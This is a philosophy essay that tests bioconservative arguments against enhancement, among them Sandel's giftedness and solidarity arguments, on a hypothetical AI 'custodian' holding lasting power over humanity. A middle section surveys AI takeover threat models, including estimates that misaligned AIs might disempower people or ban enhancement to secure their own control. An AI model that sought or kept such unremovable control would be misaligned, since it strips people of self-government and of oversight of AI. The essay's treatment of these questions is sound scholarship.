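# Bioconservative arguments for an unenhanced humanity, and whether they would favour an AI that kept people unmodified

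## What bioconservatives defend, and why an AI that barred enhancement would test their case

Human enhancement is the use of medicine or technology to raise a person's capacities beyond health or the normal human range. Bioconservatives oppose it, or at least its radical forms, because they think it would damage something valuable about being human. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to enhance themselves, even far past present human limits. Their debate took its present form between 2001 and 2007 and was almost entirely about human choices, such as parents selecting a child's genes, athletes taking drugs, and legislatures deciding whether to allow either. The literature on artificial intelligence raises the possibility that a very capable AI might take lasting control of human affairs, keep people alive and healthy, and never let them alter themselves. Humanity would then stay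 roughly as bioconservatives want, though people would not have chosen this.

### Therapy, enhancement and the objections that matter

Growth hormone illustrates the difference between therapy and enhancement. Some children's pituitary glands make too little of it, and without treatment these children grow up much shorter than they otherwise would. A doctor who injects one of them with synthetic hormone is practising therapy, which means treatment that prevents or cures disease or restores normal function. The same injections might add a few centimetres to the height of a healthy boy with short parents, who would otherwise probably reach about 160 centimetres as a man. He has no disease to treat, so for him the injections are enhancement. Medical practice has not kept strictly to this distinction, which is hard to draw well. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the hormone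 for some very short children with no known deficiency.

If enhancement went far enough, it might produce posthumans, beings descended from humans or created by modifying them, with capacities far greater than any present human's. Some bioconservatives object even to small enhancements, such as a few extra centimetres of height, while others object only to changes on the posthuman scale.

In *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, the philosophers Roache and Clarke divide the bioconservative position into a moral claim, that enhancement is intrinsically wrong, and a political claim, that states should therefore ban or severely restrict it. They point out that even if there is something valuable about being human, it does not follow that anyone should stop a person who wants to give it up. They call the main opponents of bioconservatism bioliberals, people who think enhancement is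 neither intrinsically wrong nor unusually risky. They describe transhumanists as bioliberals who also think enhancement is desirable.

"Intrinsically wrong" is a little too narrow, because some of the best-known bioconservative worries are about consequences for society, such as what enhancement would do to its sense of solidarity. These worries still belong to bioconservatism because better drugs and fairer access would not resolve them. A more useful test is which objections would remain if a treatment were perfectly safe and free to everyone who wanted it.

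Applying that test to growth hormone removes the objections that it has side effects and that only rich families could afford the injections. One objection that remains applies to any arms race and has nothing to do with being human. Height is partly a competitive advantage, so if every child gained five centimetres, none would gain an advantage over the others, and many would have had injections for nothing. The distinctively bioconservative objections that remain are the fears that people would lose a sense that talents are gifts, that solidarity between the lucky and the unlucky would weaken, and that people would divide into ranks, along with the belief that human dignity depends on human limits and the wish to conserve human nature as it is.

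### The debate of 2001 to 2007

President George W. Bush set up the President's Council on Bioethics in 2001 and chose Leon Kass, a bioethicist trained as a physician and biochemist, to chair it. Its members included the political theorists Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel. In 2003 the council published *Beyond Therapy*, a report on using biotechnology for ends other than healing, such as better children, superior performance and longer life.

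Much of what followed grew out of that work. In The New York Sun's *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*, Yuval Levin, who served on the council's staff, describes how Sandel wrote a paper for the council in 2002, expanded it into an essay for the *Atlantic Monthly* in 2004, and then into the book *The Case Against Perfection*. Levin finds it strange that the book never directs its readers to *Beyond Therapy*, which covers much of the same ground. Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* came out in 2002. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had published a case against the genetic design of children in 2001. In 2002, the American health lawyer George Annas and two colleagues proposed an international treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic alteration.

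Political labels are a poor guide to this group. Habermas comes from the German left, and Sandel, as Levin remarks, is no conservative. Sandel also closes his book by defending stem cell research on unused embryos, which shows that someone can oppose enhancement and still welcome a good deal of biotechnology.

The replies came mostly from philosophers working in Britain. Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that prospective parents should select whichever of their possible children they expect to have the best life. Nick Bostrom defended the dignity of posthumans in 2005, and John Harris argued in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007) that enhancing people is sometimes a duty.

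Roache and Clarke surveyed the debate and thought it had reached an impasse. Bioliberals kept asking what exactly enhancement would destroy, and bioconservatives kept answering that the question missed the point. Kass wrote that in this area "initial repugnances are hard to translate into sound moral arguments". Fukuyama called the essential human quality "Factor X" and conceded that it had no simple account. Roache and Clarke reply that such intuitions can be biased, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants a ban, since citizens of most Western states expect the law to leave competent adults alone unless they threaten significant harm to others. This is a strong argument about legislation, but it is weaker against a bioconservative who only wants to persuade people that they would be wise to decline enhancement.

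### Bostrom's "crunch"

Transhumanists, for their part, had a name for a future in which enhancement never comes. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as the risk of an event that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted such outcomes into four classes:

- In a **bang**, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
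- In a **crunch**, human life continues in some form, but something permanently thwarts humankind's potential to develop into posthumanity.
- In a **shriek**, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

Bostrom's examples of crunches include a collapse that leaves too few resources for a second industrial civilization, and a world government, perhaps run by a religious or ecological movement, that uses surveillance or mind control to make itself permanent. They also include "technological arrest", in which the step to posthumanity turns out to be too difficult. By Bostrom's definitions, if people lived in peace and good health for a million years but stayed much as they are because they never found a way to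 become posthuman, they would have suffered an existential disaster, a category that also includes extinction.

The definition of a crunch does not justify that verdict. People have the potential for all sorts of things, including cruelty, and nobody mourns when that one goes unrealised. Losing a potential is a loss only if what it would have led to is worth having. Bostrom recognised that counting extinction as a bang rests on a similar implicit assumption, that being alive is not worse than not existing. If Schopenhauer was right that it is better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide would be no disaster. Bostrom was blunter about shrieks: "Unless we know what is 'desirable', we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks." The paper has no such remark about crunches, but classing them as existential disasters also requires the premise that posthumanity is worth reaching, and worth so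 much that missing it for good belongs in the same category as extinction.

Bioconservatives deny that premise. They think a future without posthumans may lose nothing and may avoid a good deal of harm. They can still object to some crunches. Bostrom cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a crunch because its static society keeps people from developing any further. Fukuyama begins *Our Posthuman Future* with the same novel, as a warning about where biotechnology leads. Both find Huxley's world terrible, but a bioconservative can condemn its drugs, conditioning and irremovable government without wishing that anyone in it had become posthuman.

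Bostrom's later paper *The Future of Humanity* (2009) used more neutral vocabulary. It divided long-run futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity, and avoided calling growing technological capability "progress" because the word implies improvement. Bostrom also conjectured that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. People could have these capabilities without using them, but if research continues, a lasting plateau in which people remain unmodified would require every generation in every country either to decline available enhancements or to live under someone who forbids them. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom thought a watertight technological ban would be exceedingly difficult in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance,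 but an AI with lasting power over everybody would not face that difficulty.

### Why an AI might keep people alive, and might not leave them as they are

Here, "AI custodian" means an AI that holds lasting power over humanity, keeps people alive and decides what they may do to themselves. The idea dates back to at least 1970, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers that had gained control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets" (quoted in Sparrow, 2023, *Friendly AI will still be our master*).

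Recent writers mostly treat survival of this kind as a secondary outcome of a larger disaster. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe an "extinction doctrine", which holds that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligent AI (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain) and end up extinct or permanently disempowered. Its proponents tend to expect extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the disempowerment of surviving humans as a distinct endpoint, reached only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever regaining it. Depending on AI, or handing decisions over for a time, is not enough. A custodian that nobody can remove could well meet this standard. If so, custody might be an existential catastrophe because of the lost agency alone, and a bioconservative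 could agree with that without placing any value on posthumanity.

Bostrom briefly considered a custodian in 2002, in a footnote to his list of crunches, and was unsure how to classify it. He wrote that if a badly programmed superintelligence held humanity back indefinitely, the outcome would be a shriek, unless the system was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, in which case it would be a "whimper". Given the footnote's place and reasoning, he must have meant "crunch". But in another footnote he describes posthumanity as a society of highly enhanced beings "that we might one day be able to become", and nobody becomes the custodian. The people living under it stay human under either classification, so "crunch" is the more natural word for what happens to them.

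A powerful AI with goals its makers never intended might still keep people alive, because doing so would take so few resources. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well below one billionth of the resources it could eventually use. A very slight concern for people would then be enough to save them. That concern might be left over from training, or other powerful agents might give the AI a reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the probability of some such small motivation at perhaps 85%, and the chance that it would not be enough at around 20%, for instance because the AI is impatient or is racing against rival AIs. After adding other causes of death, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned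 AIs take over, and expects about half of all living people to die in that case.

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and readers' estimates vary widely. One commenter accepted the structure of the argument but still put the chance of even a little caring at no more than 10 to 15%. In a 2026 *Shortform* post, John Clark Levin expected a sharper split between relatively few deaths and outright extinction, partly because people would fight back. A custodian is a case of the outcome with few deaths.

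*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post of 2025, also assumes that preserving humanity would take few resources. It argues that humans would probably not let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources, and that AIs trained on human writing might feel the same about us. The future it describes resembles custody, except that no rule forbids people to change. They can grow as far as their small allotment of matter and energy allows, though that scarcity keeps them below the ruling AIs.

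In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) models an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants what people own and make. If it has no rivals and people cannot escape, how much it can take in future depends on how productive they remain. A patient AI will therefore take part of their output and leave the rest, as a rational autocrat would. Thompson does not discuss enhancement, but the model seems to weigh against a ban. An AI that lived off human output would have reason to make people stronger and cleverer, and would forbid enhancement only if cleverer people threatened its control.

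In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They don't expect it to spare people for being useful or out of concern for them. In an online supplement to the book, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, they note that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, and that the remaining horses were still useful or had owners who loved them. They argue that people could not stay useful to a superintelligence, because it could get more out of the same matter and energy by rearranging them. This directly challenges Thompson's argument, in which the AI needs people to go on producing. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument seems stronger if the AI is capable enough to replace human production entirely. It doesn't answer Greenblatt's point about the resources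 needed to keep people alive, which doesn't depend on people being useful. The disagreement with Greenblatt is over whether an AI would care about people even slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would, and in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

Their other objection, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, matters more here. They argue that even an AI that cared about humans and wanted to preserve them would probably want to make some changes. A wish to preserve something mixes with whatever else one wants, so the thing preserved ends up altered. Many human conservationists, for example, would remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonizing parasites from the nature they want to protect if they had the power.

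Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI changes someone into an extremely different person without informed consent, for example by rewiring their brain to approve of the change. But he does not count it as extinction if people knowingly turn themselves into "very inhuman beings". A bioconservative would accept the first judgement but not the second, because they fear that humanity will lose itself through its own choices, even if those choices are informed.

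Custody therefore requires an odd combination of preferences. The AI must care whether people survive, have no wish to improve them, and stop them from improving themselves. None of these writers predicts that combination or estimates its probability, and it is surely less likely than survival in general, but ways it could arise are easy to imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares list, among the many ways that caring could go wrong, an AI that governs humanity by the values of the 2020s, however much those values chafe as people grow wiser. Bostrom imagined a small group choosing the goals of the first superintelligence, so that the future reflects its owners' peculiar convictions, and those owners could be bioconservatives. The AI might also ban enhancement for its own security, if only enhanced people could hope to overthrow it.

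### The case of custody

The hardest version of this scenario for bioconservatives is one in which people live comfortably. The AI keeps them safe, feeds them and treats their diseases. It does not modify them itself, but it permanently prevents them from enhancing themselves or their children, and they cannot remove it. People who live this way are in the AI's custody. A child with growth hormone deficiency gets hormone injections, but a healthy short boy does not, and neither will any of his descendants.

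If an AI custodian starved or tormented people, bioconservatives would condemn it for the same reasons as everyone else, so a better test of their arguments is a custodian that treats people well. People would then remain unmodified, but the decision would not be theirs, and bioconservative arguments differ over which of these facts matters. Someone who values a state of the world, such as the survival of human nature or the absence of an enhanced caste, has at least some reason to approve of custody. Someone who values an attitude, such as humility about talents we did not make, may find nothing to admire in people who stay within their limits because they have no choice. Sparrow would object on the more general ground that people who live by a kind master's permission are still unfree.

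The burden of proof that Roache and Clarke place on bioconservatives also loses its practical force under an AI custodian, which has no voters to convince. Kass, Sandel, Fukuyama, Habermas and Annas were writing for parents, doctors, citizens and lawmakers, and in their works of those years none of them considered an AI that would enforce their conclusions. Any conclusion about custody drawn from their arguments is an inference, and it is least secure where they assumed that people could have chosen otherwise.

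## Giftedness: the argument against mastering our own nature

Michael Sandel's case against enhancement is mostly about what it would do to the people who want it. He called this "the hubris objection" in *What's Wrong with Enhancement* (Sandel, 2002), a working paper for the President's Council, and kept the same core argument in *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004), an *Atlantic* essay. Both pieces rely on "giftedness", his word for the fact that our talents are not wholly our own doing, and also for the attitude of someone who recognises that fact. Sandel fears that enhancement would weaken this attitude, even though the fact would remain true.

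### The objections Sandel rejects

Sandel thinks the usual objections to enhancement miss what is wrong with it. Many people worry about the child's autonomy. If parents give a daughter genes for musical talent, they seem to point her towards a particular life before she can have any say in it. Sandel replies that no child chooses her own genes. If her parents didn't choose them, chance would. The objection also doesn't explain why many people feel uneasy about adults who enhance themselves.

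Sandel also quickly sets aside the objection that enhancement is unfair. Some athletes have always had better genes than others, and we don't think this makes a race unfair, so a safe enhancement open to every runner would add no unfairness. If poor families could not afford to make their children taller, the state could subsidise the treatment, and it could tax the buyers to compensate everyone who ended up relatively shorter. He thinks we would still have to ask whether we want a society where parents feel they must spend a fortune to make their children a few inches taller.

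Sandel has more sympathy for the complaint that enhancement takes the achievement away from the athlete. As drugs do more of the work, our admiration shifts from the player to the pharmacist. In the 2002 paper, he imagines a baseball player with implanted chips that turn every pitch in the strike zone into a home run. Such a player would hardly be acting at all. But Sandel thinks the deeper danger is too much agency. He calls this "hyper-agency", an ambition to remake nature, including our own, to suit our desires.

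Sandel's evidence for this comes partly from farm animals. Suppose we could alter the gene that makes hens want to roam, so that hens in battery cages no longer felt frustrated. They would suffer less, and nobody's achievements would be any less their own. If the change still bothers us, he thinks, it must be because we sense that even animal life is not ours to master without limit. But we might instead think the cage is what's wrong, and dislike an alteration that makes it easier to keep using cages.

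### The argument step by step

Sandel builds his positive case from sport and parenthood. The baseball player Pete Rose lacked great natural gifts and excelled through grit, while Joe DiMaggio made excellence look effortless. Sandel asks which of them would disappoint us more if we learned that he had taken drugs. He thinks the point of sport is excellence, which consists partly in displaying gifts the athlete did nothing to earn, so he disagrees with those who would say Rose because the drug replaced his effort. Nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves a bigger contract. On this view, a doped athlete is still striving, only by technological means, and the doping corrupts a practice that honours natural talent.

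Parenthood matters more to Sandel. We choose our friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we do not choose our children, so parenthood teaches what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". May distinguishes accepting love, which affirms the child as she is, from transforming love, which seeks her well-being. Parents owe their children both, because accepting love alone slides into indulgence and neglect, while transforming love alone leads parents to badger the child and in the end reject her. Sandel thinks parents who design a child have let the wish to transform take over. Even if they never become tyrants, they have damaged the relationship and lost a chance to become humbler and more sympathetic.

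Put as a series of steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Our talents and powers are not wholly our own doing.
2. When people recognise this, they stay humble about what they have, and they limit how much they blame themselves and each other for what they lack.
3. Enhancement expresses a drive to master human nature, and it strengthens that drive.
4. As the drive grows, people lose sight of how little of themselves they made, and they come to answer for traits that used to be a matter of luck.
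5. Enhancement therefore erodes humility and enlarges blame.

The first step is hard to dispute, and it would stay true in an enhanced world. In *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, a sympathetic reconstruction of Sandel, Hauskeller (2011) observes that it takes talent to create talent. Anyone who gives herself a better memory must already be able to want one, judge that it is worth having and bring it about. A girl whose parents picked her genes would be no more self-made than anyone else. Since enhancement would not turn people into their own creators, the argument has to be that enhanced people would forget that they had not created themselves.

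On Hauskeller's reading, Sandel therefore thinks enhancement harms whoever does the enhancing, whereas most debates are about whether the enhanced person would be better off. Parents who enhance their child have lost a virtue even if the child is perfectly happy. Hauskeller grants that this loss is only a prima facie reason against enhancement, since other goods might be worth some loss of humility.

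Sandel predicts that enhancement would cause an "explosion" of responsibility. People often say the opposite, that it would reduce responsibility because the drug and not the person would deserve the credit. A coach can now blame a basketball player for missing a rebound because he was out of position, and in the future may blame him for being too short. Sandel reports that players on some professional teams already face criticism for "playing naked" when they take the field without amphetamines or other stimulants. Parents would likewise have to answer for choosing the right traits for their children or failing to choose them.

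A person loses humility by coming to believe something false about herself, whereas responsibility would grow because people really could choose more. Parents who can choose their son's height have either chosen it or declined to, so they would be responsible however humble they were. The worry about responsibility therefore depends on which choices exist, and hardly at all on anyone's attitude. This distinction becomes important once an AI controls the choices.

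Sandel does not intend this as an argument against medicine. He says that healing "does not desecrate nature but honors it", because it lets a child's natural capacities flourish rather than overriding them. Nor does he object to training or education, which cultivate existing gifts. He does object to what he calls hyperparenting, the anxious management of children's sporting and academic careers, and he accepts that it resembles genetic enhancement in spirit. Defenders of enhancement use this resemblance to argue that both are acceptable, while Sandel uses it to criticise both.

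Vaccines, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), are harder to classify, because they prevent disease by strengthening the body's defences, sometimes beyond what is normal. Sandel supports prevention as well as cure, so he must think prevention honours nature too. But he can't derive this from giftedness, because a weak immune system is as unchosen as a strong one.

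### Whether giftedness can say what to leave alone

Leon Kass (2003), himself a bioconservative, made this complaint. He thought Sandel had correctly described the enhancers' attitude, but pointed out that nature's giftedness "also includes smallpox and malaria, cancer and Alzheimer's disease". Gratitude for the given world may persuade us that some things are not ours to alter, but we cannot work out which ones from gratitude alone. We accept some gifts as they come, improve others by training, and fight others "like the plague".

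Kass thinks Sandel overlooked a second meaning of "given". The word can mean bestowed, like a present, or fixed and specified, like the givens in a mathematical proof. Cockroaches and humans are equally bestowed, but each has its own fixed nature. Turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanize him, and Kass suspects that turning him into something more than a man might do so too. He concludes that something precious in human nature ought to restrain us. His account of what that is rests on a view of human dignity, not on giftedness.

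Hauskeller replies that Kass has confused the given with the gifted. Anything can be given, but a gift has to be good, or at least seem good to whoever receives it. It is also something we have not earned, had no right to demand, and ought to look after. On this definition, Sandel does not have to cherish diseases such as malaria and smallpox. But if only good things count as gifts, we must already know which parts of our nature are good before we can use giftedness to protect them, and Kass's main point was that this knowledge is missing. Hauskeller's definition also allows enhancements to count as gifts. A girl whose parents give her an excellent memory has received something good that she did not earn and had no right to demand.

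The bioethicist Arthur Caplan objected that a gift needs a giver and that nature offers no plausible candidate. Hauskeller answers that people are grateful all the time without having anyone to thank, for their sight, for healthy children, or for being alive. He thinks this gratitude is more basic than gratitude to other people, since someone who could not see life's goods as undeserved would not appreciate a present either. Kahane (2011), by contrast, argues in *Mastery Without Mystery*, which attacks Sandel's idea of the unbidden, that treating the outcome of a purposeless process as literally a gift is a kind of idolatry, because it casts an indifferent universe as a benefactor.

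Sandel could give up gratitude and keep most of his argument, because a person can be humble about a talent just by knowing she was lucky to have it, without thanking anybody. Humility would then be simply an accurate view of how much of one's success was luck. That would also help Sandel answer critics such as the transhumanist Max More, who, as Hauskeller reports, dismisses humility as a false virtue invented by the Church.

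Hauskeller also argues that the pursuit of improvement can devalue what we already have. Bostrom once imagined posthuman music that would be as much better than Mozart as Mozart is than bad Muzak. If that makes Mozart worthless, Hauskeller says, then good things are good only until something better turns up. The posthumans' music would become worthless too, and they would have no more reason to be satisfied than we have. This is a fair warning against restlessness but a weak argument against enhancement, because someone can love Mozart, think his music is good in absolute terms, and still want to hear something better.

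### Kamm's objection and Sandel's reply

The moral philosopher Frances Kamm attacked the third step, about the drive to mastery. Kurtulmuş (2018) explains in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel’s The Case Against Perfection* that Kamm distinguishes between wanting mastery as a means to something else, as one goal among several, and as one's only goal. Parents who want control over genes so that their daughter will have a good memory care about her welfare, which lies outside their own will. Someone who values mastery as one goal among others can still be delighted by unplanned good things. Even a person who wants only mastery may act permissibly. Kamm imagines a scientist seeking a cure for congenital blindness purely to conquer nature. We might not admire him, but he does nothing wrong by finding the cure.

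A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called Kamm's response "absolutely devastating". It is, if Sandel's claim is that a bad motive makes enhancement wrong, but he denied this in his 2007 book. Kurtulmuş reports that Sandel said he was concerned with enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being", whatever motivates a particular parent or athlete. Hauskeller defends him along similar lines. Sandel is asking whether a society that pursues enhancement is wise and what its members would lose, since their lives could become poorer even if all their motives were kind.

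This reply works, but it makes Sandel's argument depend on a prediction about how whole societies would come to think. Kurtulmuş notes that such losses can go into an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, provided we count things like parental love among the benefits. He also doubts the prediction, because two people with identical genes can fare very differently, and parents who picked every gene would still not control how their child turned out. The philosopher Allen Buchanan likewise sees no danger of a "giftedness shortage". Hauskeller answers that people may stop noticing luck even if plenty of it remains.

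That is possible, but Sandel's evidence for it is anecdotal: pushy parents, stimulants in the locker room, and advertisements for the eggs of tall women with high test scores. Kahane expects the reverse. In vitro fertilization is unpleasant and uncertain, and parents who go through it to select an embryo may learn more about the limits of their control than parents who conceive easily. Clinics have let some couples choose a child's sex since before Sandel wrote, so researchers could study whether those couples accept their children less readily than other parents do. Neither Sandel's essay nor Hauskeller's defence of it cites such a comparison.

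### Giftedness under an AI custodian

Applying these arguments to custody takes some inference. A father under custody might want to buy growth hormone for his short but healthy son. The ban stops him from buying it but doesn't change what he wants, and he may feel no humility about going without. He can also put the same ambition into coaches and tutors, which the custodian allows and which Sandel thinks are morally closer to genetic enhancement than people suppose. If the problem is the father's attitude, the custodian hasn't changed it.

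An enforced limit may still teach humility, though, since every limit that did so before biotechnology was one people couldn't escape. Sandel says parents learn humility because they care deeply about their children "and yet cannot choose the kind we want". He doesn't claim that they learn it by declining to design them. In 1900 no parent could have ordered a tall, musical son, and if parenthood taught humility then, it did so by leaving people no choice, as custody would.

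In 1900 nobody could have made the boy taller. Under custody the hormone exists and children with a deficiency get it, but the father is refused it for his son. Hauskeller says we have no right to gifts, which is a sensible reply to someone disappointed with nature. It is less convincing when an agent could easily help and also stops everyone else from helping. The father's resentment would be natural, and might well be justified.

 

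Custody does much better on responsibility. No coach could blame a player for being short, and no parent would have to answer for failing to order a taller child. Custody may also protect people from blame better than voluntary restraint would. Where enhancement is available, families who decline it have made a choice that their children or neighbours can hold against them. Sandel's "explosion" of responsibility includes blame for failing to choose, so parents could escape it only if nobody could enhance. An effective human ban would give the same protection, so this supports making enhancement unavailable to everyone but doesn't specifically support rule by an AI. Some blame would remain under custody, since people could still blame the custodian.

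Whether a child's genes would still be "unbidden" depends on what the word means. Kahane distinguishes what is unbidden for a particular person from what is absolutely unbidden, which happens independently of anyone's agency. If a speaker cancels a talk, the cancellation is unbidden for the organisers but not for the speaker. Under custody, a child's genes would be unbidden for the parents but not absolutely unbidden, because the custodian could have changed them and decided not to.

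That decision might be quite remote from any particular child. If the custodian let parents' genes combine at random and never examined the embryos, it would have chosen to rely on chance, but chance would still settle which child they had. But a custodian that treats disease has a reason to examine them. Suppose it screens every embryo, repairs the gene for a fatal illness and leaves the genes that affect height. It is then more like an editor who corrects some sentences and approves the rest without having written them.

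Sandel may not need anything to be absolutely unbidden. He speaks of the blessing of seeing ourselves as creatures of "nature, God, or fortune", and as Kahane points out, if God exists then nothing happens independently of all agency. Religious people have still been humble. The Moravian Church once drew lots to decide whether couples should marry, because its members believed the lots expressed God's good will. People under a custodian would also live with the results of a draw that a greater power had allowed. To accept those results in the Moravians' spirit, they would have to believe that the power was good and knew what it was doing. They would have no reason to believe this if it had barred enhancement only to protect its own position.

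The custodian would also have more mastery over human nature than any designing parent. Kahane argues that forbidding technology to preserve the unbidden is nearly self-defeating, because the ban is another attempt at control. He suspects that opponents of enhancement want "a very predictable and *familiar* kind of unpredictability". That criticism would apply fully to people who built a custodian to keep humanity as it is, but not to people who lost control of an AI by accident and found that it had barred enhancement for its own reasons. If Hauskeller is right that mastery harms the one who seeks it, no human suffers that harm in the accidental case, and the giftedness argument gives no clear reason to think the people are worse off.

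Sandel would still have grounds to object to an AI that held people in custody and kept them unmodified. A farmer who leaves his caged hens' genes alone still has dominion over them. If life is not subject to unlimited mastery, as the 2002 paper holds, that should restrict confinement as well as genetic modification. In Sandel and Balint's *An Interview with Michael Sandel* (2021), Sandel still opposes using biotechnology to remake our nature, but he also describes civic freedom as the capacity to share in self-government. People in the AI's custody would have no share in deciding whether they or their descendants could change.

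## Solidarity: the argument that unchosen talents give people reason to share

Besides humility and responsibility, Sandel expected enhancement to weaken solidarity, the willingness of fortunate people to share with less fortunate ones. In a 2007 post about Sandel's book on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Harry Brighouse considered solidarity the most important of the three. It is also the easiest to test, because economists have run large experiments on whether people share more when they think the inequality between them is due to luck.

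Sandel describes two reasons for sharing. People who don't know which of them will fall ill have a selfish reason to pool the costs, and people who think their talents were a matter of luck may feel they owe something to those who got less. He treats the collapse of insurance pools as a model for what would happen to this feeling of obligation, but self-interest and obligation work quite differently.

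### Insurance without ignorance

Suppose 100 people buy health insurance together. Fifty of them can expect to need treatment costing 1,000 each a year, and the other fifty 5,000 each, but neither they nor the insurer can tell who is in which group. The expected bill is 300,000 a year, so an insurer that only covers its costs charges everyone 3,000, which is a fair price as far as any buyer knows.

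Then a genetic test tells everyone which group they are in. The healthier people are paying 3,000 for cover that should cost 1,000, so they leave and insure one another at that price. The people left in the old pool cost an average of 5,000 each, so their premium rises to 5,000. Treatment still costs 300,000 in total, but each healthier person no longer pays 2,000 a year towards a sicker person's care. Sandel calls the original arrangement a "simulacrum of solidarity" because people were subsidising each other without feeling any obligation to.

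Nobody in this example has been enhanced. The pool broke up because of knowledge from the test, which would still be available under a ban on enhancement. Biotechnology might even bring the pool back together. If doctors could make the sicker half as healthy as the rest, everyone could insure together for 1,000 each, and the total bill would fall to 100,000.

Compulsory insurance can work even when people know their own risks. Sandel mentions that the US Senate had recently voted to prohibit genetic discrimination in health insurance, and Congress passed such a law in 2008. That ban alone would not keep the pool together, because healthier people could still leave. Switzerland forbids insurers to charge sick people more for basic health insurance, and also requires every resident to buy it. Under rules like these, all 100 people would go on paying 3,000 after the test.

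The healthier half would then know they were paying 2,000 more than their expected costs, and in a democracy the insurance would need enough of them to accept this. They would have some selfish reasons to accept it, such as worry about the genes of their future children. But many would probably also need to believe they owed something to people with worse genes. Compulsory insurance can therefore replace ignorance, but it depends more on the sense of obligation that Sandel thinks enhancement would destroy.

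### From luck to an obligation

Sandel thinks the best reason to say that the successful owe something to the worst off is that their own talents were good luck. A singer did nothing to get her voice, so she would be wrong to assume that she is entitled to everything the market will pay for it. She ought to share some of the money with people who lack such a gift through no fault of their own. The political philosopher John Rawls had already argued that nobody deserves their natural talents. Sandel predicts that if people could choose their talents, the successful would be even more inclined to see themselves as self-made, while those at the bottom would seem "simply unfit, and thus worthy of eugenic repair".

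This argument doesn't depend on ignorance. The singer knows exactly how good her voice is and can still think she was lucky to have it. The healthier half in the insurance example could likewise learn their test results, consider themselves lucky and choose to stay in the pool. The example predicts they will leave because it assumes they are selfish, so it can't show whether enhancement would change what anyone believes they deserve.

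To support his prediction, Sandel would need evidence that people share more when they attribute success to luck, that they see inborn talent as luck, and that enhancement would stop them from seeing it that way.

### What people do when luck decides

There is good evidence that people share more when luck decides who gets what. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden asked 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians to divide real money between two strangers who had done the same small job online. One stranger stood to get six dollars and the other nothing. Some participants learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had been more productive. All participants could leave the money where it was or move any amount to the loser.

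When a lottery had decided the winner, 53.5% of the Americans split the money equally, compared with 15.3% when productivity had decided. The Norwegians were more egalitarian in both cases, but the share who split equally fell similarly, from 78.4% to 35.6%. The economists measured the remaining inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the gap between their incomes divided by the total. It runs from 0 for an equal split to 1 when one person gets everything. Replacing luck with productivity raised it by 0.195 in the United States and 0.152 in Norway, so the Americans let the winner keep roughly 60 cents more of the six dollars, and the Norwegians roughly 45 cents more.

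The cost of transferring money mattered much less. In another version, a lottery again picked the winner, but the winner lost two dollars for every dollar that reached the loser. This had no clear effect on how much inequality people accepted in either country.

The same team, with one more colleague, then ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, reported in *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025). According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, the average Gini coefficient was 0.366 when luck had decided the winner and 0.678 when productivity had. On average, a lucky winner ended up with about $4.10 of the six dollars, and a productive one with about $5.03.

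That average covers a large disagreement about luck. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists, explains that Norwegians mostly refused to let one person keep everything because of luck, while people in China largely accepted it. He adds that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, since in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning. Sandel's argument seems to assume a view closer to the Norwegian one. Where people think it is fine to be rich by chance, reminding the rich of their luck may not make them more generous.

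### Whether people count talent as luck

The evidence gives Sandel less support on whether people see inborn talent as luck. When productivity decided the winner, participants knew who had done better but not whether the winner had tried harder or been born quicker. Even so, more than four in five Americans and nearly two-thirds of Norwegians gave the more productive worker the larger share. Almås and colleagues concluded that researchers still had to find out how people treat accidents of birth and weigh ability against effort.

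*The Talent Paradox* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of that question with a large survey of Americans. Respondents accepted inequality caused by talent more readily than inequality caused by luck, even after the researchers adjusted for how much control respondents thought people had over each. A further experiment suggested that this is because people think someone who has acted on a talent owns what it produces, even if she had no control over having the talent. So an American might agree with Sandel that the singer did nothing to deserve her voice and still think the ticket money is hers.

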